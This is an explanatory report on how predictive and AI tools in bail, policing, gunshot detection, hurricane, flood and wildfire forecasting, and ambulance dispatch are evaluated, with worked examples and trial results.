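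Suppose 100 women each have a 40% chance of being attacked without protection, and all receive protection that halves the risk. About 20 are then attacked, so a tool that correctly predicted 40 attacks without protection seems to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the agency adjusts the tool to predict 20, some of the women may lose their protection, and attacks will rise again. Similarly, about 14% of women whom VioGén rated low risk suffered further harm, but that was after whatever the police did for them. The rate might have been higher without that help.

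Patrols can raise the number of recorded crimes by discovering some that would have gone unrecorded, and at the same time lower it by deterring others. The net effect could make a forecast look more or less accurate than it is. Flood forecasters don't have this problem, because their decisions don't affect whether a river rises.

### What each remedy assumes

Records from a more lenient judge can fill in some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the 600 releases in the first example came from a strict judge, while a lenient colleague released 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, of whom 162 reoffended. Only 100 outcomes are now missing, so the rate if everyone were released must lie between 16.2% and 26.2%. A researcher can also have the tool choose 300 of the lenient judge's 900 releases to detain, then compare the number who reoffended among the remaining 600, whose outcomes are all known, with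 the 90 who reoffended among the strict judge's 600. This comparison is fair only if the court assigned cases to the two judges more or less at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier studies of bail data that used such differences in leniency.

The 72 additional reoffenders can be attributed to the 300 additional releases, giving a rate of 24%, only if the lenient judge released everyone whom the strict judge would have released. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses how that condition can fail when judges observe or interpret evidence differently. For example, one judge may be reassured by a steady job and another by a clean record, so each releases some people whom the other would jail.

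Another approach uses agreement among decision-makers. If they all consistently reject a certain kind of case, the researcher assumes that accepting such a case would have led to a bad outcome. This works if they agree because they are right, but they may agree because the law leaves them little choice. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

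A more cautious researcher can report a range. With no assumptions about the people in jail, the range is 9% to 49%, which is too wide to be much use. Assuming that they would have reoffended at least as often as the people released, and at most twice as often, narrows it to between 15% and 21%. Critics can see this assumption and substitute their own. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop methods for calculating such bounds on a tool's performance using the recorded facts about each case. Getting an exact answer requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, those with missing outcomes are like the rest, and that every kind of person has some chance of having an outcome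 recorded.

Random checks need much weaker assumptions. If a tool leaves 10,000 cases unflagged, an agency can investigate a random 300 of them. Finding three real events would suggest that the tool missed about 100 in total, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 290. Police can similarly send some patrols to randomly chosen places. The check must be able to establish the truth, though, and be ethically acceptable. Listening again to an emergency call harms nobody, but visiting a randomly chosen family to look for child abuse is an intrusion, and no court will release a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous.

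### Predicting both outcomes: bail in Utah

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that conventional risk scores predict the wrong thing. These scores estimate what a defendant will do if released, but the judge also needs to know how much cash bail would change that. They divide defendants into four groups. "Safe" defendants would avoid rearrest whether or not the judge imposes cash bail, and "hopeless" defendants would be rearrested either way. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only if released without cash bail, and "backlash" defendants only if the judge imposes it. A triage score would give the probability that a defendant belongs to each group.

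The difference matters even in a simple version. Let p₀ be the probability of rearrest after release and p₁ the probability after cash bail. Count a new crime as a cost of 1 and cash bail itself as a cost of c. Under the risk-score approach, the judge imposes bail when p₀ > c. If a crime after bail counts as much as any other crime, the triage approach gives a different rule:

Impose bail when p₀ − p₁ > c

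Suppose c is 0.15. One defendant has a 40% chance of rearrest if released and 35% under bail. Another has a 25% chance if released and 5% under bail. The risk-score rule imposes bail on both and ranks the first as more urgent. The triage rule releases the first defendant, because bail would reduce the risk by only five percentage points, and imposes bail on the second, whose risk would fall by 20 points.

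Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because a judge can't both release someone and impose bail on the same occasion. The method avoids this problem by requiring the total loss to be a sum of separate losses, one for each possible outcome, so the rule needs only the separate values of p₀ and p₁. Estimating these from past cases requires a second assumption, that among defendants with similar files, the judge's choice was unrelated to how they would behave.

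That assumption is unusually plausible in Utah, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officer's sworn account, and used an open-source language model to turn those accounts into numbers for the analysis. The assumption could still fail, for example if a judge recognised a defendant's name.

The data came from a randomised trial in four counties, related to another trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and eight facts about criminal history, for a random half of defendants. Local rules turned the score into a recommendation. The analysis covers 9,855 cases and includes only each person's first arrest during the study.

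| | Judge did not see PSA | Judge saw PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, share of all cases | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Cash bail although PSA recommended release, share of all cases | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| New arrest or citation: judge and PSA both favoured release | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| New arrest or citation: cash bail, PSA favoured release | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| New arrest or citation: released, PSA opposed release | 17.4% | 15.9% |
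| New arrest or citation: judge and PSA both opposed release | 23.1% | 23.9% |

Judges were much harsher than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). When it recommended release, they imposed cash bail about 80% of the time without seeing it and 72% of the time after seeing it. In rearrest figures covering two years, defendants whom the PSA would have released were rearrested more often if they were given cash bail than if they were released (14.0% against 9.8% where the judge did not see the PSA). The judges may have spotted dangers that the PSA missed, or bail may have done harm, and the raw figures don't show which.

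Whether judges decided better with the PSA depended on how much weight one gives to the different harms involved. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the more the results favour showing judges the PSA, because judges who see it impose bail less often. Adding a penalty for needless bail at first strengthened that result, but less so as the penalty grew, and for many combinations of weights neither showing nor withholding the PSA was clearly better. In some settings that focused on missed court dates, the best policy under the triage approach used far less cash bail than the best policy under the risk-score approach, even though both gave the same weight to the harm of bail. Imai and colleagues did not build a triage score that a court could use. Someone would first have to decide how to weigh these harms.

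### Field trials of predictive policing

Field trials avoid some of these problems by comparing what happens when police use a tool with what happens when they don't. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested a model adapted from earthquake forecasting in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, the model and a crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes, each 150 metres square, for each 12-hour shift. A random draw decided which map the officers received. The two kinds of map looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. The trial ran for 510 days across the divisions.

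To measure accuracy, the researchers also ran silent trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. These kept patrols from directly affecting the results, although in Los Angeles the model was still learning from crimes recorded on days when officers had followed its predictions. The model predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did.

The evidence on crime reduction is weaker. Patrols that followed the model were associated with an average 7.4% reduction in crime as a function of patrol time. The crimes measured were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government register of evaluations. The analysts' maps had less than half that effect, which was not statistically significant. But this difference in significance doesn't establish that the model beat the analysts. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that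 several of the study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a different model in 2012. According to RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), three districts received maps of blocks where the model predicted a high risk of property crime, while three others received maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special operations. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, reports no significant difference in property crime. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because it had only six districts and monthly counts varied widely. The institute also mentions poor implementation and a flawed theory as possible explanations. The result is weak evidence that forecasts are useless, but it gives a police chief no reason to pay extra for them.

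Atlanta reached a more optimistic conclusion with less evidence. R Street reports that when the city piloted PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell there by 8% and 9% and rose elsewhere, and that the police then began using the software citywide. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the zones may have differed from the rest of the city for reasons other than the software.

Other tools name people instead of places. In late 2013, as Lum and Isaac recount, a Chicago police commander visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police, but he was one of about 400 people on the city's Strategic Subject List, or "heat list". The list used arrest and location data to forecast involvement in violence. An independent evaluation found that the programme had no significant effect on crime but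 increased arrests of the people it targeted, although they were no more likely to be involved in crime. An analyst who used arrests to check the list's accuracy would have counted those extra arrests as correct predictions.

Police departments in several American states still use some form of predictive policing, but some cities have restricted it by law. Los Angeles ended LASER, a programme aimed at gun violence, in 2019, partly because it labelled people inconsistently.

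### Gunshot detection

Gunshot detectors use microphones to locate suspected gunfire and alert the police. If officers arrive and find a victim, a witness or spent cartridge cases, the alert was evidently correct, but they may often find nothing. The sound could have been a firework, or someone could have fired a gun, picked up the cases and left.

Suppose officers respond to 100 alerts. They find evidence of a shooting at 12, establish that 3 were fireworks and find nothing at the other 85. A vendor that counts only proven errors against the tool can claim 97% accuracy, while an auditor who counts only proven shootings in its favor will report 12%. The true share of alerts caused by gunfire (the positive predictive value) could lie anywhere between the two. The auditor's figure shows how often an alert gives officers something to act on, which helps in deciding whether the responses are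 worth their time. The vendor can fairly object that this figure doesn't prove the 85 unexplained alerts were false, but it has no better grounds for counting them as gunfire.

Firing a gun at known times and places would measure how many shots a gunshot detection system detects. To measure false alarms, investigators would instead need independent evidence, such as video, about a random sample of alerts. The Policing Project's *Six Steps Policymakers Can Take Now for Safer and More Effective AI* recommends that agencies also find out whether using the system leads to more arrests for gun crime or to less gun crime, though arrests are only a proxy for crime.

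## How are AI warnings of floods, fires and storms tested?

Weather forecasters can check almost every forecast within days. For example, they can observe a hurricane's path, which does not depend on their forecast. Courts cannot check predictions about jailed defendants this way, because they never learn what those defendants would have done if released. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a new forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares those forecasts with its best reconstruction of each storm's path and winds.

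The NHC also accounts for how hard the storms were to predict. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 forecasts with a simple formula based on a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. For Atlantic forecasts made two days ahead, the average error in the storm's position was 99 km for the official forecasts and 353 km for the formula, a 72% improvement. If the storms had been unusually easy to predict, the formula would have done well too. The report compares models with each other only on occasions when all of them made a forecast.

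Even so, the events that matter most are rare. The Atlantic had five hurricanes in 2025, and the comparison of models at five days is based on 59 forecasts, many of them made six hours apart for the same storm. The climate is also warming, so old records are less useful for predicting the next heatwave. A model may have to forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data.

### Scoring a warning

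Suppose a service watches one river for 1,000 days and the river floods on 20 of them.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| No warning | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Forecasters call sensitivity the probability of detection, which here is 15 of 20 floods, or 75%. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no flood followed, 25 of 40, or 62.5%. It equals one minus the positive predictive value. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which a vendor may prefer to quote because it is much lower. The false positive rate is the share of days without a flood that had a warning, 25 of 980, or 2.6%.

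Many forecasts give a probability instead of a yes or no. The Brier score for these forecasts is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none) over all the days, so lower is better. Someone who forecast a 2% chance of flooding every day would score 0.0196. If the service stated 37.5% on its 40 warning days and 0.5% on the rest, matching how often floods occurred, it would score 0.0143, an improvement of 27%. If it issued the same 40 warnings but treated each as a certainty and every other day as safe, it would score 0.030, worse than the person who says 2% every day.

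Lead time is the interval between a warning and the hazard. The NHC issues a warning about 36 hours before dangerous winds or storm surge are expected, and a less certain "watch" about 48 hours before. Waiting longer would make the forecast more accurate but leave people less time to evacuate. In 2025, the average error in a storm's forecast position was 37 km at 12 hours ahead and 300 km at five days.

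### Why one forecast can justify different actions

For an evacuation, the cost-based threshold takes a convenient form. Let C be the cost of evacuating and L the loss that evacuating would prevent. A false alarm costs C, and a miss costs L − C more than acting would have, so the earlier formula becomes

Evacuate when p > C / L

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the river will flood tomorrow night. Clearing a campsite beside it would cost £5,000 and prevent £500,000 of harm in a flood, so clearing it is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 1%. Evacuating the town would cost £2.5 million and prevent £10 million of harm, so its threshold is 25%. The 20% forecast therefore justifies clearing the campsite but not evacuating the town. The town might still put buses on standby, because that costs little and has a lower threshold.

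The calculation is harder when lives are at stake. Evacuating a nursing home can kill some of its frail residents, which raises the probability of danger needed to justify the move. But evacuation takes so long that the manager has to decide early, while the forecast is still uncertain. A service that issues only "warning" or "no warning" sets one threshold for everyone. A forecaster can't choose the right threshold for every household and institution, but can give them a trustworthy probability.

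### AI models at the National Hurricane Center

Traditional weather models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn patterns from decades of weather data and run in minutes. The NHC first used AI models in live operations in 2025, and Google DeepMind's performed best. The table gives average position errors for Atlantic storms, converted to kilometres from Cangialosi and colleagues' figures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a leading physics model and an AI model.

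| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 58 | 91 | 151 | 312 |
| Google DeepMind | 49 | 77 | 123 | 321 |
| ECMWF physics model | 70 | 121 | 190 | 323 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 85 | 146 | 238 | 671 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 59 |

DeepMind's model predicted the position of Atlantic storms more accurately than the official forecast out to four days. At five days its error was 9 km larger, but that difference means little with 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day error was 162 km, compared with 207 km for the official forecast. It did less well on wind speed, where it roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic and was worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. NHC forecasters could see and use the model's output during the season, so these results do not cleanly compare people with software.

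Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's own AI model predicted the season's hurricane tracks better than its physics model did, but showed essentially no skill on intensity. One likely reason is that AI models usually learn from a grid with points about 28 km apart, which blurs a hurricane's strongest winds. DeepMind got round this by also training its model on records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, as Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

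Their test was well designed. They settled the model's design using 2022 storms, then tested it on storms worldwide from 2023 and 2024, training only on data from before each test year. They also used six-hour-old model runs, because those are what a forecaster would have had. Five days ahead, the average position error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (a set of slightly different runs that shows the range of possible outcomes). That amounts to about 30 hours of extra warning at the same accuracy.

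DeepMind's staff led that study, and its co-authors include Cangialosi and Martinez, so the NHC's report isn't a fully independent check on it. But other researchers can score the same storms, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) did in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* They work mainly at a French research institute and the insurer AXA, and they tested a related DeepMind model that lacks the special cyclone training. It predicted storms' positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds. Because the test included only storms that reached hurricane strength, it can't measure how often a model predicts a hurricane that never forms.

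In September, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported interim figures for the 2026 season that again put DeepMind's model ahead of the official track forecasts. The figures came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and another co-author of the DeepMind study. Conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Isaias came ashore in the western Panhandle in early October as a Category 2 storm.

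The success with Isaias is weak evidence because it covers only one storm, so the season-long averages deserve more weight. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that after a similar success with Hurricane Melissa in 2025, both the NHC's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, and a DeepMind representative warned against judging a model by one storm.

### Forecasting weather that has never happened before

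*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared three leading AI models with ECMWF's physics model. For the record-breaking extremes, it used cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some point on the map broke the record for that place and month. The 2020 cases included 162,751 heat records, though one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points. Two of the AI models beat the physics model on ordinary temperatures at most lead times, but all three did worse on records at almost every lead time. The further a record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts were capped.

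Choosing cases by what happened has a drawback that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do splendidly on the days when records fell, and nobody would count the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran other checks, which also favoured the physics model. Six months later a team that included Zhang looked again. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored four models on the same weather in 2022 and found that the ranking depended on the score. These were the results for heat records, with the last column calculated from their other figures:

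| | Records missed | False-alarm ratio | False alarms per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 47% | 65% | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 182 |

For every 1,000 heat records, the physics model catches 263 more than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra record caught. The physics model is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and Aurora is better for everyone else. One of the scores that favoured AI penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, although for most public warnings the miss should carry the heavier penalty.

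The AI models miss records largely because of how developers train them. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, it will forecast 35°C and miss the 50% chance of breaking a 38°C record. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, which may be 40°C.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that AI and physics ensembles gave for heat over land in 2022. In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, two DeepMind models had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models.

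Records occurred 48% more often than the uncorrected physics ensemble's probabilities implied. If it understated every probability by that much, a 20% forecast should have been about 30%, and a city that opens cooling centres at 25% would wrongly keep them shut. A routine statistical correction closed this gap, but the corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than the AI models.

The case against AI forecasts of heat is therefore much weaker now, at least for models that give probabilities. It would be rash to assume the same for wind, because Wessel and colleagues didn't test it, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that even the newer models underestimate the strength of cyclones.

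An AI model may be able to forecast a storm that is unprecedented in one area if its training data include similar storms elsewhere. In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, when the most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third model, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm. The first two probably succeeded because they had learned from similar or stronger storms in other parts of the world.

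In an earlier experiment that Sun and colleagues also describe, researchers tested this idea by training an AI model on data without any cyclones of Category 3 or above. The model could not forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed those cyclones from the data for only one ocean, it could still forecast Category 5 storms there. A model may therefore be able to forecast a storm that is new to Dubai if similar storms have occurred elsewhere, but it may fail on one stronger than any of its kind on Earth. An agency can ask a developer to run this sort of test before a disaster happens.

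### Floods and fires

River floods suit the same methods, because gauges record the water level whatever the forecast was. It is harder to tell how a model performs on the many rivers without gauges. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, studied this in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* by hiding some gauges from Google's model during training and then testing it on those rivers. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of Europe's global flood system, or better. This is good evidence about river flow, but much weaker evidence about flash floods or the street-level flooding that a mayor needs to know about when deciding whether to evacuate.

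Wildfire detection is a different problem because the fire has already started and the aim is to find it sooner. Software checks images from mountain-top cameras or satellites for smoke or heat. A vendor may advertise the number of fires its system found before anyone phoned the emergency services. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many fires the system found late or missed, how many minutes it gained, and how often it mistook fog or dust for smoke.

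The false alarms can be overwhelming. Suppose the software checks one image a minute from each of 1,000 cameras, or 1.44 million images a day. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 144 false alarms a day. On a day with ten real fires, all of them detected, 94% of its alerts would be false. Someone has to look at each flagged image before crews set off, so an evaluation should test the software and that person together.

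A fair test of a fire-detection system needs a list of all the fires in the area, including those that only a passer-by reported. It should also cover night and haze, because a camera that works on a clear afternoon may miss smoke in the dark. Someone other than the vendor can light small controlled fires without telling the vendor when, much as investigators can fire a gun to test a gunshot detector. For satellites, the time between passes matters as much as the software, because a satellite that first passes overhead four hours after a fire starts can't give an early warning.

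People can change the course of a small fire, unlike that of a hurricane. If crews put the fire out in ten minutes, nobody can tell whether it would have burned a town or gone out by itself. Counting "fires stopped" may therefore overstate what a detector has achieved, and the minutes of warning gained are a better measure.

### Keeping a forecaster between the model and the public

The NHC tested the new AI models with outside partners before using any of them for operational decisions, Hogsett explains in a National Weather Service question-and-answer page. During the 2025 season, its forecasters began consulting the AI models alongside the physics models, satellite images and their own experience. In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the blends of models that guide its forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the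 shots* (2026).

A specialist still makes the final forecast. Dan Brown, the NHC's head of operations, told the news agency AFP that individual models can swing wildly from one run to the next, and that specialists decide which ones to trust for a given storm. State and local officials, not the NHC, order evacuations, and they know about the roads, the shelters and the people who can't drive. An error in DeepMind's model can therefore be kept from causing a needless evacuation if a forecaster or official notices it.

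KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters kept their predictions close to DeepMind's model even though many physics models disagreed with it. They had good reasons, including a full season of scores and the steadiness of AI models from run to run. But forecasters can't easily see why the model predicts what it does, and if they always follow it, they will also follow it when it is wrong.

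Physics models remain useful partly because they make different errors from AI models. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to get the same records wrong, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Agreement among five AI models may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts. Most AI models also need a physics-based system to estimate the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. In 2025, some of the AI models available to the NHC did not reliably deliver their output on time.

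### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Forecasters have long worried that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Some of the strongest evidence for this comes from American tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They controlled for other causes as far as they could, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the data don't capture.

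Survey evidence is more reassuring. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that people's impressions of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate also did not predict whether they reported taking protective action. However, self-reports are weaker evidence than data on deaths, so it would be unwise to assume that false alarms are harmless.

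Accepting more false alarms can still get more people out of danger. Suppose a service detects 70% of floods and 60% of residents act on its warnings, so 42% of the people in danger get out. If it lowers its threshold, it detects 85% of floods, but the extra false alarms cut the share of residents who respond to 55%, so about 47% get out. Fewer people would get out than before only if the response fell below about 49%, which a service can check by surveying residents after each warning, including the false ones.

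## Does a better model lead to better ambulance dispatch?

Ambulance dispatchers have to decide whether to act on alerts that are often false. Only two published randomised trials seem to have compared dispatchers' decisions with and without an AI tool. In Copenhagen, the software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but it did not measurably improve their decisions. In Sweden, a model with modest predictive power probably helped dispatchers choose who should get the next ambulance, though the evidence is fragile.

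### Copenhagen: an alert during the call

Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training, and all of them took part in the trial. Each time the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The alert read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to the trial's registry entry, Emergency Medical Services Copenhagen's *Machine learning assisted recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*. When an alert was withheld, the system recorded its time but did not display it. A dispatcher who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the system had hidden one, had not detected a possible arrest or was not working.

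Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls but analysed only 654. They excluded false alerts, because there was no cardiac arrest to recognise, as well as repeat calls, calls from the police and cases in which someone had already started chest compressions. These exclusions probably did not bias the comparison, even though they removed 87.5% of the calls after randomisation, because the rules were fixed beforehand and an alert could hardly affect whether a call met them.

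| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the software's alert | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher started compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time until those instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

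The software recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts barely sped them up. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

The alerts may still help, since the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 percentage points in recognition to a gain of 6.8. The published p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the alerts had no effect, is 0.15. A standard test on the published counts gives about 0.23, which leads to the same conclusion. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, because the software had beaten the dispatchers by that much on recorded calls. But the trial covered only cardiac arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised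 90.5% of those without help, so a 10-point gain was impossible. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points would need about 1,700 arrests in each group, which would take seven years at this trial's pace.

Most of the alerts dispatchers saw were wrong. Of the 2,581 calls in the group with visible alerts, 2,122 were not cardiac arrests. That is about five alerts a day across the whole centre, four of them false. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have treated all 2,122 as cardiac arrests, plus another 2,161 if alerts had also been shown in the other group. The extra demand for ambulances would have been smaller than that, because nearly two-thirds of those callers were getting a full emergency response anyway.

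The system also failed to process a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small for the load. The downtime affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally, so it did not bias the comparison, and the researchers extended the trial to make up for the missed calls. In routine use, however, the downtime would limit the benefit, because software that processes 75% of calls and detects 85% of the arrests among them can alert dispatchers to only about 64% of all arrests. Even if the gain of 2.6 points were real, it would shrink to about 1.7 points across the whole city.

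Blomberg and colleagues blame the disappointing result on dispatchers not following the alerts, and think more training might have helped. Their data show that dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests despite an alert, but not why. Dispatchers might have stopped trusting the software after repeated false alerts, or might not have noticed the message while questioning a caller. The researchers estimate that full compliance would have caught 54 more arrests, but 32 of those were in the group where dispatchers saw no alerts, so ignored alerts can account for at most 22.

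A simpler explanation is that the software mostly detected arrests that dispatchers could recognise themselves. Lee and colleagues describe a later analysis of the same software's errors, in which missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. All of these would presumably hinder a dispatcher too. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts what to listen for and applied this on every call, which would have improved recognition in both groups and hidden some of the software's benefit.

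### Sweden: choosing who gets the next ambulance

Spangler and colleagues tested a tool for a different decision in the MADLAD trial, which ran at two dispatch centres in central Sweden from February 2021 to December 2024. Dispatchers used the tool when at least two adults were waiting and there weren't enough ambulances for all of them. A nurse had already judged that each patient needed an ambulance, but not one with lights and sirens. Restricting the tool to these patients limited the harm that bad advice could do. Dispatchers also didn't use it when the decision should depend on something other than medical need, such as distance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold.

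When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on a screen and pressed a button. A random draw then determined whether the dispatcher saw the tool's advice. If so, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest risk score, and its colour showed the model's confidence. Otherwise, the server calculated the scores but hid them. Either way, the dispatcher chose a patient after talking with the nurses who had assessed them.

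The model used each patient's age and sex, the answers to the nurse's questions and the words in the nurse's notes. It predicted four outcomes:

- an abnormal finding when the ambulance crew first examined the patient
- treatment by the crew
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens
- admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days

Judging the trial by these outcomes would have favoured the model, since dispatchers may have had a different idea of who needed an ambulance most. It could also have been circular, because some outcomes are staff decisions that might depend on who got the first ambulance. The researchers instead used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS in the crews'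 first measurements.

NEWS was not completely independent of the model, though, because the researchers had weighted the four predictions so that the combined risk score would behave like NEWS. Compared with dispatchers, the model also tended to prioritise patients with breathing difficulty or fever, which both raise NEWS. Someone with a painful fracture and normal vital signs would get a low NEWS, even if an experienced nurse had good reason to send help quickly.

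The analysis covered 1,245 situations. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. Dispatchers therefore beat chance by 6.8 percentage points without the tool and 12.6 with it. The odds of a correct choice were 28% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). That interval ranges from no benefit to a substantial one.

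The tool had a similar effect at the first centre when choices were judged by the four outcomes the model had learned to predict. With the tool, 69.6% of choices were correct, compared with 63.0% without it. The tool also seemed to speed up decisions. The median time between entering the patients and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

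The main result is less reliable than it looks, for several reasons. Spangler and colleagues planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for a deadline is less worrying than stopping once the results look good, but it left them with too little data.

Some dispatchers also seem to have worked around the randomisation. Dispatchers entered 1,845 situations, and the researchers excluded 350 of them, nearly all because the dispatcher had compared the same patients again before sending an ambulance to any of them. The first draw had hidden the advice in 200 of the 350, more than chance would easily explain. Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers were trying again, hoping to see it. The researchers had expected this and programmed the server to repeat its first draw for the same patients, but adding another patient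 to the list triggered a new one. If dispatchers tried again mainly when the choice was hard, the two groups may not be comparable. The researchers removed another 250 situations because a patient later declined to take part. The remaining groups were similar in age and sex, which is reassuring but is little evidence that the choices were equally hard.

The p-value was 0.047, just below the conventional cutoff of 0.05. Some vital signs were missing, so the researchers had a computer fill the gaps with ten sets of plausible, partly random values. They acknowledge that changing the random seed, the number that starts this process, can push the p-value above 0.05. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial. The tool probably helped a little, but a second trial could easily show no effect.

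The result also depends on updating the model. The researchers retrained it once when its predictions seemed to be getting worse, and updated it again when the second centre joined. The trial didn't test what happens when an agency installs the model and never updates it.

### Why the results might differ

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Which patient gets the next ambulance? |
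| Form of the advice | Alert without reasons | Mark beside one patient, with more information on request |
| Timing | During the call, unrequested | When an ambulance became free, at the dispatcher's request |
| Correct decisions without the tool | 90.5% | 62.5% (55.7% by chance) |
| Correct decisions with the tool | 93.1% | 68.3% |

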